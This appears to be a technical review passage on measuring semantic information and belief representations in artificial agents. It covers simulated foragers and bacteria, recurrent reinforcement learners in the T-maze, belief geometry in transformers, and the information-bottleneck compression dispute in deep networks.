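| What the scrambling preserves | Information left (bits) | Agents alive |
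|---|---|---|
| Direction and colour | 2 | 100% |
| Direction only | 1 | 100% |
| Colour only | 1 | 50% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% |

Scrambling the colour does not reduce survival. Merging any "food on the left" state with a "food on the right" state sends some agents the wrong way, so no φ can reduce the information below 1 bit without killing some agents. One of the two bits is therefore semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the ratio of semantic to total information the semantic efficiency, which is one half here.

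Information about food can be useless too. In their own worked model, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which one, so it has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the food. The agent can eat anything within one step, so it gains nothing by telling the three middle places apart. Merging them leaves three groups with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The amount of semantic information is the entropy of these groups, 1.37 bits.

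### A forager with a noisy sensor

The agents in these examples start with their information, but most animals have to collect it as they go. For this case, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the transfer entropy from environment to agent instead. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a simulated forager.

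The forager moves at constant speed through a square with about 1,000 food items, which decay and reappear at random. It burns fuel steadily, and each item refills a tenth of its tank. It collects any food within a radius r and detects food up to a distance R = 4r. When it detects an item, it turns towards the item and holds that heading until it next collects something. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime, starting from half a tank.

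Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding an error to its heading, drawn evenly from a fraction η of the full circle. At η = 0 it aims perfectly, and at η = 1 it sets off in a random direction. A detection narrows the heading down to a fraction η of the circle, so it transfers

T = log₂(1/η) bits

Halving the noise adds one bit. The researchers ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

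With random headings a forager lives, by their formula, about 0.83 times as long as a full tank would last, and without any food it would live 0.5 times as long. As the information per detection increases, lifetime rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off on a plateau. The plateau exists because the forager doesn't need to aim exactly. An item at the edge of sensor range is out of reach only if the heading is wrong by more than the angle whose sine is r/R, which is about 14.5 degrees here. The critical noise is therefore

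η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R) = 0.080

or 3.64 bits per detection. More precision than this hardly lengthens the forager's life. Neither speed nor fuel consumption appears in the formula, and the threshold did stay in the same place at six speeds and under four patterns of searching.

The plateau isn't quite flat, though. A forager that aims slightly wrong takes a slightly longer route, which shortens its life by up to about 4%, according to the researchers' approximate bound. This is a problem for the original definition, which allows no loss of viability. If every extra bit helps a little, every bit is semantic, and since a perfect heading takes infinitely many bits to specify, the forager would need an infinite amount. The 3.64 bits mark the point below which losing information shortens the forager's life much more.

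They also depend on the kind of noise. The error has the same spread for all food, but the agent needs less accuracy to reach closer food. At a distance of 2r, an error of 30 degrees still leads it to the item, so log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits are enough. At the density in the simulation, about five items lie within sensor range on average, so many targets are closer than the edge of that range. A sensor that blurred near food more than distant food could discard further information without causing any misses. Finding the least information a forager needs would require searching over many kinds of noise, and Sowinski and colleagues varied only one.

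### A bacterium that counts to nine

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Semantic Information in MC* (molecular communication) that this forager is unrealistic because it always knows where the nearest food is. They simplified an established model of how bacteria follow nutrients. Their bacterium lives on a 10 by 10 grid with a moving food source. At each step it senses between 0 and 9 nutrients in its own cell and the adjoining ones. If it senses none, or fewer than a step earlier, it moves to a random neighbouring cell, and otherwise it keeps going straight. It starves if it goes too long without eating.

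The scrambling here is a cap on the nutrient count, so a bacterium capped at 3 can't distinguish three nutrients from eight. Brand and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations and measured viability as the share of bacteria still alive. To handle plateaus that are not quite flat, they also relaxed the definition to accept the least transfer entropy that keeps survival within 10% of its original level.

Caps of 4 and above made little difference to survival, while lower ones reduced it substantially, except that a cap of 3 was enough when food was scarcest. More food means higher counts, so a bacterium with a low cap reaches its limit sooner and can no longer sense whether the concentration is rising. The information a bacterium needs therefore depends on its environment as well as on the bacterium itself.

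The choice of tolerance is also somewhat arbitrary. In the scarcest environment, survival rose roughly linearly with transfer entropy, so there is no natural threshold. The amount of semantic information therefore depends directly on whether the researcher tolerates a loss of 10% or 5%.

All these results come from simulations. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review, suggests testing them physically with synthetic cells, since experimenters can program the chemical signals that pass between the cells.

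### When information amounts to representation

One can accept that the direction bit keeps the two-bit agent alive and still doubt that the agent represents where the food is. Carrying information can't be enough, because almost everything correlates with something. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it isn't a map of the ink. The example is from Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, which proposes four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature:

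- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that withstands small changes in circumstances.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Mutual information bears only on the first condition. Scrambling goes further and shows that the agent's survival depends on the information, but an experimenter has to alter the internal states themselves to learn which one is responsible.

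Like Haugeland, many philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Fred Dretske, who built his theory of knowledge on information, met this requirement by proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and misrepresents when it fails to indicate it. A related approach, teleosemantics, derives the function from natural selection. For example, selection favoured frogs that snapped at small dark spots because those spots were usually flies, so the state that triggers the snap is mistaken when the spot is a pellet.

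Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject this approach because it applies only to things shaped by natural selection, which leaves out synthetic organisms, and because it makes meaning depend on the past. They want a definition based on what the system does now. In their framework, misrepresentation occurs when information has negative value, so that the agent would do better without it. Their example is a variant of the five-place model in which the agent walks away from the food's remembered location. This agent has the same 2.32 bits of information and 1.37 bits of semantic information as the food-seeker, but its ΔV is −13.7 bits instead of +22.1. (The ΔV values are in bits of the agent's own entropy, and their size depends on the 100 bits that the model assigns to being dead.) *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026)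 likewise constructs controllers with identical information profiles and opposite outcomes.

However, it is hard to see this as misrepresentation, because the food-avoiding agent's memory matches the true location of the food in every run. The fault lies in how the agent uses that memory. Yetman makes the same distinction in an argument with the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Shea grounds content in relations that a system can exploit, such as correlations or the correspondence between a map and a city, and holds that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure. Yetman replies that someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round still has a map, even though they will reliably get lost.

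The sign of ΔV also describes a whole set of runs rather than a single one, so an agent that is usually right about the food but wrong today still has information of positive value.

Mutual information by itself can't identify today's error either, because it is an average over the four combinations of cell and block. Each combination has a pointwise value, log₂ [p(e,m) / (p(e) p(m))]. For the memory cell that matches a block's size 90% of the time and carries 0.531 bits, this value is log₂ (0.45/0.25) = 0.85 bits when cell and block match and log₂ (0.05/0.25) = −2.32 bits when they don't. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits.

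The negative value marks a combination that occurs less often than it would by chance, which need not be a mistake. If the cell's state means "the block is large with a probability of 90%", a small block doesn't make it false, since one in ten blocks that occur with that state should be small. The state would be false only if it meant "large", and the frequencies give no reason to prefer that reading. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition of content has the same limitation. They define the content of an internal state as the distribution of environments that go with it after the optimal scrambling. Any environment that occurs with the state has a nonzero probability in that distribution, so no single case can contradict it. The standard for error has to come from somewhere else, such as what the state is for or how the agent uses it.

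### Survival, time and other choices

In *Causal Leverage Density*, Bartlett (2024) objects to making survival the only value. The Buddha's teachings changed the world, but he might have lived just as long without them, so a measure tied to his viability would capture little of their meaning. Many artificial agents, such as the block-catching agents, don't die during a test, so an experimenter would have to replace survival with something like the number of correct decisions.

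Kolchinsky and Wolpert anticipate part of this. They argue that if an outside scientist assigns the goal, the information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system, whereas nearly any goal an agent might have requires it to continue existing. They also acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, whereas Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as "endogenously defined". Kolchinsky and Wolpert's more cautious description seems right, since the forager's lifetime was one of several possible choices. Still, that choice did little harm, because the threshold did not change when Sowinski and colleagues used other percentiles of the lifetime distribution.

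Bartlett's alternative leaves out viability. It compares the distribution of the system's possible states at time τ with and without scrambling, and divides the difference by the number of bits scrambled. This measure applies to teachings and neural networks, but it is closer to a measure of influence than of meaning because it counts any effect. For example, if the two-bit agent took a slightly different path on a red background and reached the food just as safely, the colour would still count.

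Like the original, his measure still requires a choice of what to scramble and over what time span, and the time span can decide the result. At step five, none of the two-bit agents has starved yet, regardless of what was scrambled, so the amount of semantic information is zero. After step ten, it is one bit. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025), which adapts the framework, also notes that the result depends strictly on the chosen moment. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest time spans anywhere from a tenth of a second, about the fastest reaction time, to a hundred years.

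They don't claim that their way of scrambling is the best one. Even within their method, the answer may not be unique. If an agent knows of two equally good sources of food and has time to reach only one, an experimenter can scramble its information about either source, but not both, without hurting its chances of survival. The amount of semantic information is the same in each case, but its content differs.

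Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that researchers could make these choices more objective by searching for the time span, the starting distribution and even the boundary between agent and environment that give the largest amount or value of semantic information. They think such a search might automatically identify agents in a physical system, but leave it for future work. The search would find the conditions under which information matters most to an agent, which may be very different from the conditions it lives in.

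## Recurrent reinforcement learners and their beliefs about hidden states

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which features of the world to look for in an agent's internal state. For an agent that observes only part of its world, decision theory supplies a less arbitrary target, called the belief. The belief is the probability distribution over the world's hidden states given everything the agent has observed and done. An agent that knows its belief can act as well as one that remembers its entire history.

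In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured how much information about the belief builds up in recurrent neural networks as they learn to act. The agent's internal state M is the hidden state that the network passes from each time step to the next.

### The belief and its update

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) specifies the probability p(e′|e,a) that action a turns world state e into e′, the probability p(s|e) that the sensors register s in state e, and a rule for assigning rewards. A reward t steps ahead is worth γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

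The main test in the study is the T-maze. A corridor of L steps leads to a junction, where a treasure lies either up or down. The agent's first observation shows which. After that, its sensor registers only "corridor" or "junction", so the agent has to remember the first observation until it reaches the junction. The treasure brings a reward of 4, and bumping into a wall or taking the wrong arm brings a penalty of 0.1.

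After an action a and a new sensor reading s′, the belief b becomes

b′(e′) = p(s′|e′) Σₑ p(e′|e,a) b(e) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum predicts where the action has taken the world, and the factor p(s′|e′) corrects the prediction in the light of the reading.

In a harder version of the maze, 30% of moves go in a random direction. Suppose an agent knows it is one cell short of the junction and tries to move right. It reaches the junction with probability 0.775, stays where it is with probability 0.15 (because a random move up or down hits a wall) and moves back one cell with probability 0.075. If the sensor then registers "junction", the agent's position is certain. If it registers "corridor", the agent cannot be at the junction, so the probabilities that it stayed in place or moved back rise to 2/3 and 1/3 respectively.

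The belief is enough for optimal action because the future depends on the past only through the present state of the world. If two histories lead to the same belief, every plan has the same expected reward after either of them, so the same plans are optimal after both. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) traces this result to Åström in 1965. One can also treat the belief as the state of a new problem in which nothing is hidden. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that the best policies for that problem are also the best for the original one.

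Calculating the belief requires the rules of the world, which the networks in the study do not have. They receive only observations and their own past actions, and they learn a Q-function, which gives the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts optimally afterwards. Training moves each prediction towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Nothing in this procedure refers to beliefs, but the network's hidden state and the belief are updated from the same kind of inputs, namely their own previous value, the last action and the new observation.

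Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, also construct a recurrent memory with purely linear updates that reproduces the belief exactly, as logits (log probabilities before normalisation), when the hidden states change deterministically. Logarithms help because they turn the multiplication in the belief update into addition. The construction proves that such a memory can hold the belief, but not that training will produce one.

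### Estimating the bits with a second network

The hidden states in the study consist of continuous numbers, so Lambrechts and colleagues could not count how often each one occurs. They used the mutual information neural estimator (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018. It works as follows:

- Run the agent and record its hidden state together with the correct belief at the same moment. These are the matched pairs.
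- Shuffle the beliefs among the hidden states, which destroys any connection between them. These are the shuffled pairs.
- Train a second network to assign each pair a score T, high for matched pairs and low for shuffled ones.

If the hidden state carries no information about the belief, the two kinds of pairs look alike and no scoring network can tell them apart. The better one can do so, the more information there must be. Writing B for the belief, the bound in bits is

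I(M;B) ≥ E_matched[T] − log₂ E_shuffled[2ᵀ]

where E stands for an average over the pairs. The best possible scores turn the inequality into an equality, and training the second network means adjusting its weights to push the right-hand side up.

The memory cell that matches a block's size 90% of the time shows how this works. Suppose that the scoring network gives 1 to every pair in which cell and block agree and 0 to every other pair. The average score of matched pairs is 0.9. Half of the shuffled pairs agree by chance, so the second term is log₂(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.585, and the bound is 0.9 − 0.585 = 0.315 bits. Overconfidence doesn't help, because a score of 10 for agreement makes the bound slightly negative. The best scores are the cell's pointwise values, 0.85 and −2.32, which give its true information of 0.531 bits. (The guarantee applies to exact averages, so with a finite sample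 the estimate can also come out too high.)

An agent's recurrent state M can carry more information about its belief B than about the environment's state E. For example, an agent that is 60% sure of its position and one that is 90% sure have different beliefs even if both are in the same place. Once B is known, M adds no information about E, so I(E;M) ≤ I(M;B) by the data processing inequality. In the deterministic T-maze, the two quantities are equal because the agent's history always determines E.

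### One bit to remember and 6.67 bits to store

This certainty makes the deterministic T-maze a good check on the estimator. A maze of length 50 has 51 positions before the final step and two possible treasure locations, which gives 102 states. An optimal agent visits them equally often, so the entropy of the belief is log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits, the most information a hidden state can carry about it. The estimates for the best agents reached about 6.5 bits. At length 100 the limit is log₂ 202 = 7.66 bits, and the best estimates were about 7.0. The larger gap might mean that the networks lost some information or that the estimator missed some.

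Lambrechts and colleagues trained five recurrent architectures, with four runs each, and measured both information and reward throughout training. Both increased. The table gives their correlation over all architectures and stages of training:

| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, length 50, 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
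| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The linear correlation is much lower in the longer maze, but the rank correlation is slightly higher. More information still tended to go with more reward there, but the relationship was less linear.

These correlations have the same weakness as the joint rise of R and fitness in evolved agents, because training raises both reward and information. The comparison between architectures is somewhat better evidence. LSTMs had trouble earning the full reward and also held less information, and when one architecture overtook another in reward in the longer maze, it also overtook the other in information. But an architecture that retains little for long would do badly on both measures, whether or not its other information about the belief matters.

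No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward in either deterministic maze. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy requires a minimum amount of information, but I think the maze itself contradicts this conclusion.

 

To act optimally, the agent only has to move right until its sensor registers "junction" and then take the arm that the first observation indicated, so it needs to remember just one bit. An agent that stored only this bit and its current observation would hold about 1.28 bits and earn the full reward. Position accounts for log₂ 51 = 5.67 of the 6.67 bits. A network that counted its steps perfectly but forgot the first observation would hold more than 5 bits and still take the wrong arm half the time.

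The networks probably track position because they learn to predict discounted future reward. With γ = 0.98, the treasure is worth 4 × 0.98⁵⁰ = 1.46 at the start of the corridor and 3.92 one step before the junction. A network cannot predict these values without tracking how far the agent has come, even though the right action is the same at both places. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the Q-function generally requires a richer summary of the past than the optimal policy does. The 5-bit minimum therefore applies to networks trained to predict these values, and an agent trained only to choose actions might need far fewer bits.

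### Finding a summit by altitude

In the Mountain Hike, an agent crosses a square map towards a summit and senses only its altitude. Both its altitude readings and its moves are noisy. The penalty for each step grows the further the agent is below the summit, so the best route is quick and follows the ridges. In the Varying Mountain Hike, the agent also starts facing one of four directions without knowing which, and has to work this out from how its altitude changes as it moves.

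Positions on the map are continuous, so the exact belief cannot be computed. Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of weighted guesses about the agent's state. At each step, the filter samples guesses in proportion to their weights, moves each one according to the agent's action with random noise, and reweights it by how well it fits the new altitude reading. The scoring network in MINE takes the whole set as input and sums an encoding of each guess, so the order of the guesses does not affect the result.

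Information and reward again rose together. In the varying version, reward rose steeply as the information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. The maximum isn't known here, as it is in the deterministic T-maze, so these figures don't show what share of the belief the networks captured.

All these measurements come from situations that the trained agent reaches by following its own policy. To see whether the hidden state still tracks the belief elsewhere, Lambrechts and colleagues took one architecture, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), and replaced a share of the agent's moves with exploratory ones, from none to all of them. The hidden state's information about the belief increased over training at every level, even when all the moves were random, so the networks had not merely memorised the histories that their own policy produces. Training included 20% exploratory moves, which probably helped.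 More randomness did lower the information, but this is hard to interpret because random moves also change the situations in which the agent is tested. For example, if an agent spends most of its time near the start of a corridor, there is less uncertainty about its position.

### Bits about things that don't matter

Lambrechts and colleagues then added one or four variables that drift at random and have no effect on the reward. The agent received a noisy reading of each at every step. As the GRU networks learned, they held more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, however, the networks still held more information about those variables than about the maze, even after they had learned to act optimally.

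This is because the drifting variables have much more entropy. After 50 steps, each has typically wandered about seven units from zero, while a reading is typically off by only one. The latest reading alone then provides about 3.6 bits of information about the belief concerning that variable, or about 14 bits for all four, which is more than twice the most the maze can provide. A network that only copied its sensor readings would therefore appear to encode mainly the drifting variables. Conditioning on the sensors, as R does, would remove this copied information, but Lambrechts and colleagues measured mutual information without conditioning.

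The number of bits an agent encodes about a variable therefore does not show how important that variable is. The agent's success depends on the one bit about the treasure and is unaffected by how many bits it encodes about the drift. How the amounts of information change over training is a better guide, though not a perfect one. These amounts kept changing long after the GRU networks had reached the optimal policy, and in one of the other architectures the irrelevant information did not fall at all.

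There may also be useful ways to describe a hidden state other than as a belief. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* proposes that recurrent policies can carry the co-state, a quantity from control theory that measures how a small change in the world's state would affect the total future cost. But in networks trained for reward alone, most hidden states encoded nothing about the co-state beyond what a linear readout could get from the world's state. When training explicitly rewarded encoding the co-state, nearly all of them encoded more than that. So far, the proposal is more a way to design an agent's memory than a finding about what ordinary training produces.

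### The geometry of beliefs in transformers

An estimate of 6.5 bits does not show how the network arranges the information. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the belief itself in the activations of transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Their transformers predict the next symbol in a sequence from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. The networks take no actions, so the belief update is the same as before but without actions.

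One of the processes Shai and colleagues studied, Mess3, has three hidden states. A belief about it consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that arise from all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the sequences, recorded its 64 activations after the last layer and used linear regression to map them to the correct beliefs. The resulting points formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

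The fractal in Mess3 does not show that the transformer tracks more than the probabilities of the next symbol. In that process, the belief and those probabilities are linear transformations of each other, so the regression would find the fractal even in a network that tracked only the next symbol. The second process, which emits two random bits and then their XOR, can distinguish tracking beliefs from tracking only the next symbol, because many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore represented distinctions that matter only for predicting later symbols. This geometry appeared only when Shai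 and colleagues combined the activations of all layers.

Linear regression, like any linear probe, can miss a belief that a network encodes nonlinearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the XOR process perfectly without representing the belief linearly, so training did not have to produce a linear representation. They also note that they did not test how the network updates the beliefs they found. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines these updates and argues that the attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier positions, changes the ideal update and therefore the geometry of the representations.

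Infinitely many hidden Markov models, each with its own hidden states, can generate the same sequences, and a network receives only the sequences. Shai and colleagues expect the network to track beliefs about the hidden states of the smallest such model. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) extends this to processes whose smallest generator is a quantum system. Both transformers and LSTMs came to match beliefs about that generator rather than about a classical approximation. The belief is a less arbitrary target than four hand-picked world bits, but it still depends on a choice of model.

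Shai and colleagues studied networks trained only on processes with at most five hidden states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary open-source language models, which had to work out an unfamiliar process from a prompt of 20,000 symbols. Across 40 processes, a linear readout from the best layer recovered the belief with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In three of the four families of processes, the belief is distinct from the next-symbol probabilities. They chose processes that the models predicted well, so the result does not show how often models form such beliefs.

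They also intervened on the part of the activations that carries the belief. Overwriting it with the correct belief left predictions about as good as before, while overwriting it with an unrelated one made them much worse. However, the models did not use all the information in their activations. In most cases, a separate readout trained on a layer's activations predicted the next symbol better than the model's own output.

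Transformers can also represent beliefs about different things separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) covers processes made of independent parts. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) study two simulated agents that respond to each other. A transformer trained to predict the agents' joint behaviour kept its belief about each agent in a different subspace of its activations, with an R² of at least 0.992 for both. Separate beliefs need fewer dimensions than a joint belief. For example, if one agent has three memory states and the other has three memory states and two actions, a joint belief needs 3 × 3 × 2 − 1 = 17 dimensions, while two separate beliefs need 2 + 5 = 7.

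Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the transformer's belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. This edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and producing the ideal prediction for the new belief. The method did not steer every process they tried. The transformer also models the two agents from outside, so the experiment does not show what either agent encodes about the other.

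### What success implies about information

These experiments find beliefs in particular trained networks, but a theorem can establish what any successful agent must contain, however it came about. For example, Harwood and colleagues proved that an optimal policy carries n log₂ m bits of information about a world with n states and m actions.

In the smallest case, a world with two actions and two states, one more rewarding than the other, the optimal policy carries 2 bits of information about the world. For each state, it reveals which action is more likely to lead to the better state, but not how likely either action is to do so. The result assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the world, that its policy is deterministic and has no memory, and that the reward depends only on states. Harwood and colleagues prove the result for discounted, average and finite-horizon rewards. They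 also show that n log₂ m bits, for n states and m actions, is an upper limit when the prior over worlds is not symmetric between actions.

For a world with 102 states and four actions, the formula gives 204 bits. This figure is not comparable with the 6.67 bits in the T-maze, because it measures what the policy as a whole encodes about the rules of the world, while the T-maze figure measures information about the agent's current situation in a maze whose rules never change. Harwood and colleagues also make no claim about the form in which an agent stores the information.

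Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make stronger assumptions about the agent and get a stronger conclusion. Their agent can pursue many goals, including sequences of up to d subgoals, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The world is finite, its rules stay fixed, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent again sees the state completely. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then recover the probability P of every transition from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

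√( 2P(1 − P) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability of a transition. For a transition with P = 0.5, an optimal agent that can handle 51 subgoals gives an error of at most 0.1. An agent half as likely to succeed gives the same accuracy if it can handle 101 subgoals. The model can miss rare transitions almost entirely. For P = 0.001 and 51 subgoals, the permitted error is about 0.006, six times the probability.

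Richens and colleagues also prove that even an optimal agent need not reveal any useful bound on the transition probabilities if it pursues only immediate outcomes. This is consistent with the figure of n log₂ m bits, which also holds for a single step if every state is a possible starting point. A policy can carry a precise number of bits about the world without containing a model that predicts it. In the two-state world, for example, learning which action is better gives a full bit, but either action's probability of success could still be almost anything.

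Both papers relate their results to Brooks's claim that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model. They show that good performance must depend on the world's rules. But Richens and colleagues recover their model from the outside, by querying the agent, and the agent may never compute anything like it when it acts.

Neither theorem applies to the T-maze, where the agent sees only part of the state, but the data processing inequality gives a small result of the same kind. At the junction, the sensor reading is the same wherever the treasure is, so any information about the treasure in the agent's choice must come from its hidden state. If the agent always takes the correct arm, its hidden state must contain the full bit about the treasure's location, and if it is right 90% of the time, at least 0.531 bits. This is true of any recurrent network, however it was trained, but success at the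 junction implies nothing more about the hidden state.

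## The dispute over compression in deep networks and the limits of estimation

In the deterministic T-maze, Lambrechts and colleagues could check their estimator against a known value. For most trained networks the true value is unknown, and an estimate may reflect the method more than the network. This problem is best known from the dispute over whether deep networks discard information about their inputs as they learn.

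The dispute began with *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks to sort 4,096 input patterns, each a string of 12 binary digits, into two classes. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, and they treated all the activations in a layer as one internal state M. Throughout training, they calculated how much information each layer carried about the input pattern, I(X;M), and about the correct label, I(M;Y). They plotted these two quantities against each other, with a point for each layer, in what they call the information plane.

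During the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Then I(X;M) fell slowly for thousands of passes, while the label information mostly kept rising. Fifty networks with different random starting weights followed nearly the same path. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second phase compression and attributed it to the randomness of training on small batches of examples. They believed it was largely why deep networks do well on new examples instead of merely memorising old ones. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, compression also reduced the layers' information about the label.

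### Thirty bins and one saturating unit

The activations in these networks were continuous, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. Each unit used the tanh activation function, which is nearly linear around zero but saturates for large inputs, flattening out towards −1 or 1.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code and then replaced the tanh activation function with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. In the ReLU layers, I(X;M) rose throughout training and compression disappeared. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks that classified handwritten digits, and with two other estimators.

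A single unit is enough to show why. Suppose that the input X is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and that the unit's activation is tanh(wX), where w is its weight. Any positive weight gives four different activations, so the activation always identifies the input and carries 2 bits. The 30 bins give a different answer:

| Weight w | Activation for X = 1 | Activation for X = 3 | Information after binning (bits) | Exact information (bits) |
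|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.905 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1 | 2 |

Each bin is 0.067 wide. At the smallest weight, the activations for inputs 1 and 3 share the bin just above zero, and at the largest weight they share the top bin. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so a real unit's weight follows the rows of the table from top to bottom. The binned information rises and then falls, although the unit never loses information about its input.

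Saxe and colleagues confirmed that the bins caused the compression. When they spaced the bins evenly along the input to tanh instead of its output, most layers no longer compressed. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, the information in most layers stayed at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, and only the last and smallest layers showed any drop, near the end of training.

They also tested the other two claims. Networks trained on all the data at once, which removes the randomness of small batches, compressed just as much. Some tanh networks compressed while they were overfitting, and some linear networks did well on new examples without compressing at all. The original intuition was partly right, though. In a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, a linear network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the network was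 learning the relevant inputs, not in a later phase, and the total I(X;M) never fell.

### Bits need a noise level

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, state the underlying problem in general form. In a network without noise, the input completely determines every activation. If the input is continuous, I(X;M) is infinite, because an activation of unlimited precision can encode unlimited detail about it. If the input comes from a finite list and the units are strictly increasing functions such as tanh, then I(X;M) equals the entropy of the input for practically any weights. Every layer in the 2017 experiment therefore held exactly 12 bits from beginning to end. (A ReLU can lose information outright, since it maps all negative inputs to zero.)

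To get a figure that depends on what the network has learned, one has to assume a limit on how finely the activations can be read. Binning, including the one-bit cut in the block-catching study, is one such assumption, and added noise is another. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the activation of the single unit with w = 3 gives a result that carries about 1.04 bits about the input. With a standard deviation of 0.001, it carries about 1.97 bits. Each figure is correct for its noise level, but neither measures the information in the unit independently of the noise.

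Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognised that information measures need noise to be informative about learning, but as Saxe and colleagues point out, their networks contained neither noise nor bins. Adding either only for the analysis has two awkward consequences:

- The result depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose that a linear unit multiplies an input of variance 1 by w, and that the analyst adds noise of variance 1. The unit then carries ½ log₂(1 + w²) bits, or 0.5 bits for w = 1 and 3.33 bits for w = 10. Yet if the outgoing weight shrinks to a tenth, the network with w = 10 computes exactly the same output as before.
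- Estimates for successive layers need not obey the data processing inequality. The noise added to one layer never reaches the next, so a later layer can appear to know more about the input than the layer that feeds it.

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided both problems by making noise part of the network, adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during training as well as measurement. Moderate noise barely reduced accuracy. A network that classified handwritten digits made 50 errors on average without noise and 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, but about 2,200 with 0.5.

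In a noisy version of the 2017 network, I(X;M) did rise and then fall. It fell as activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together, until the noise made them hard to tell apart. The binned estimates for noiseless networks follow the same clustering. The 2017 plots therefore recorded a real change in how the activations were arranged during training, not a loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also found that when a weight penalty kept units from saturating, the compression disappeared and accuracy on new examples rose from 97% to 98%.

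When an agent has noisy circuits or motors, the obvious noise level to use is its own. Otherwise, the experimenter has to assume a level and should show how the result changes with it.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The dispute continued because new estimators produced different results. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used estimators that adjust to a network's activity and reported compression in networks with non-saturating units, whereas earlier work had found it only with saturating ones. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed the conflicting results and the estimation methods behind them, and concluded that the compression seen in information plane plots is often geometric.

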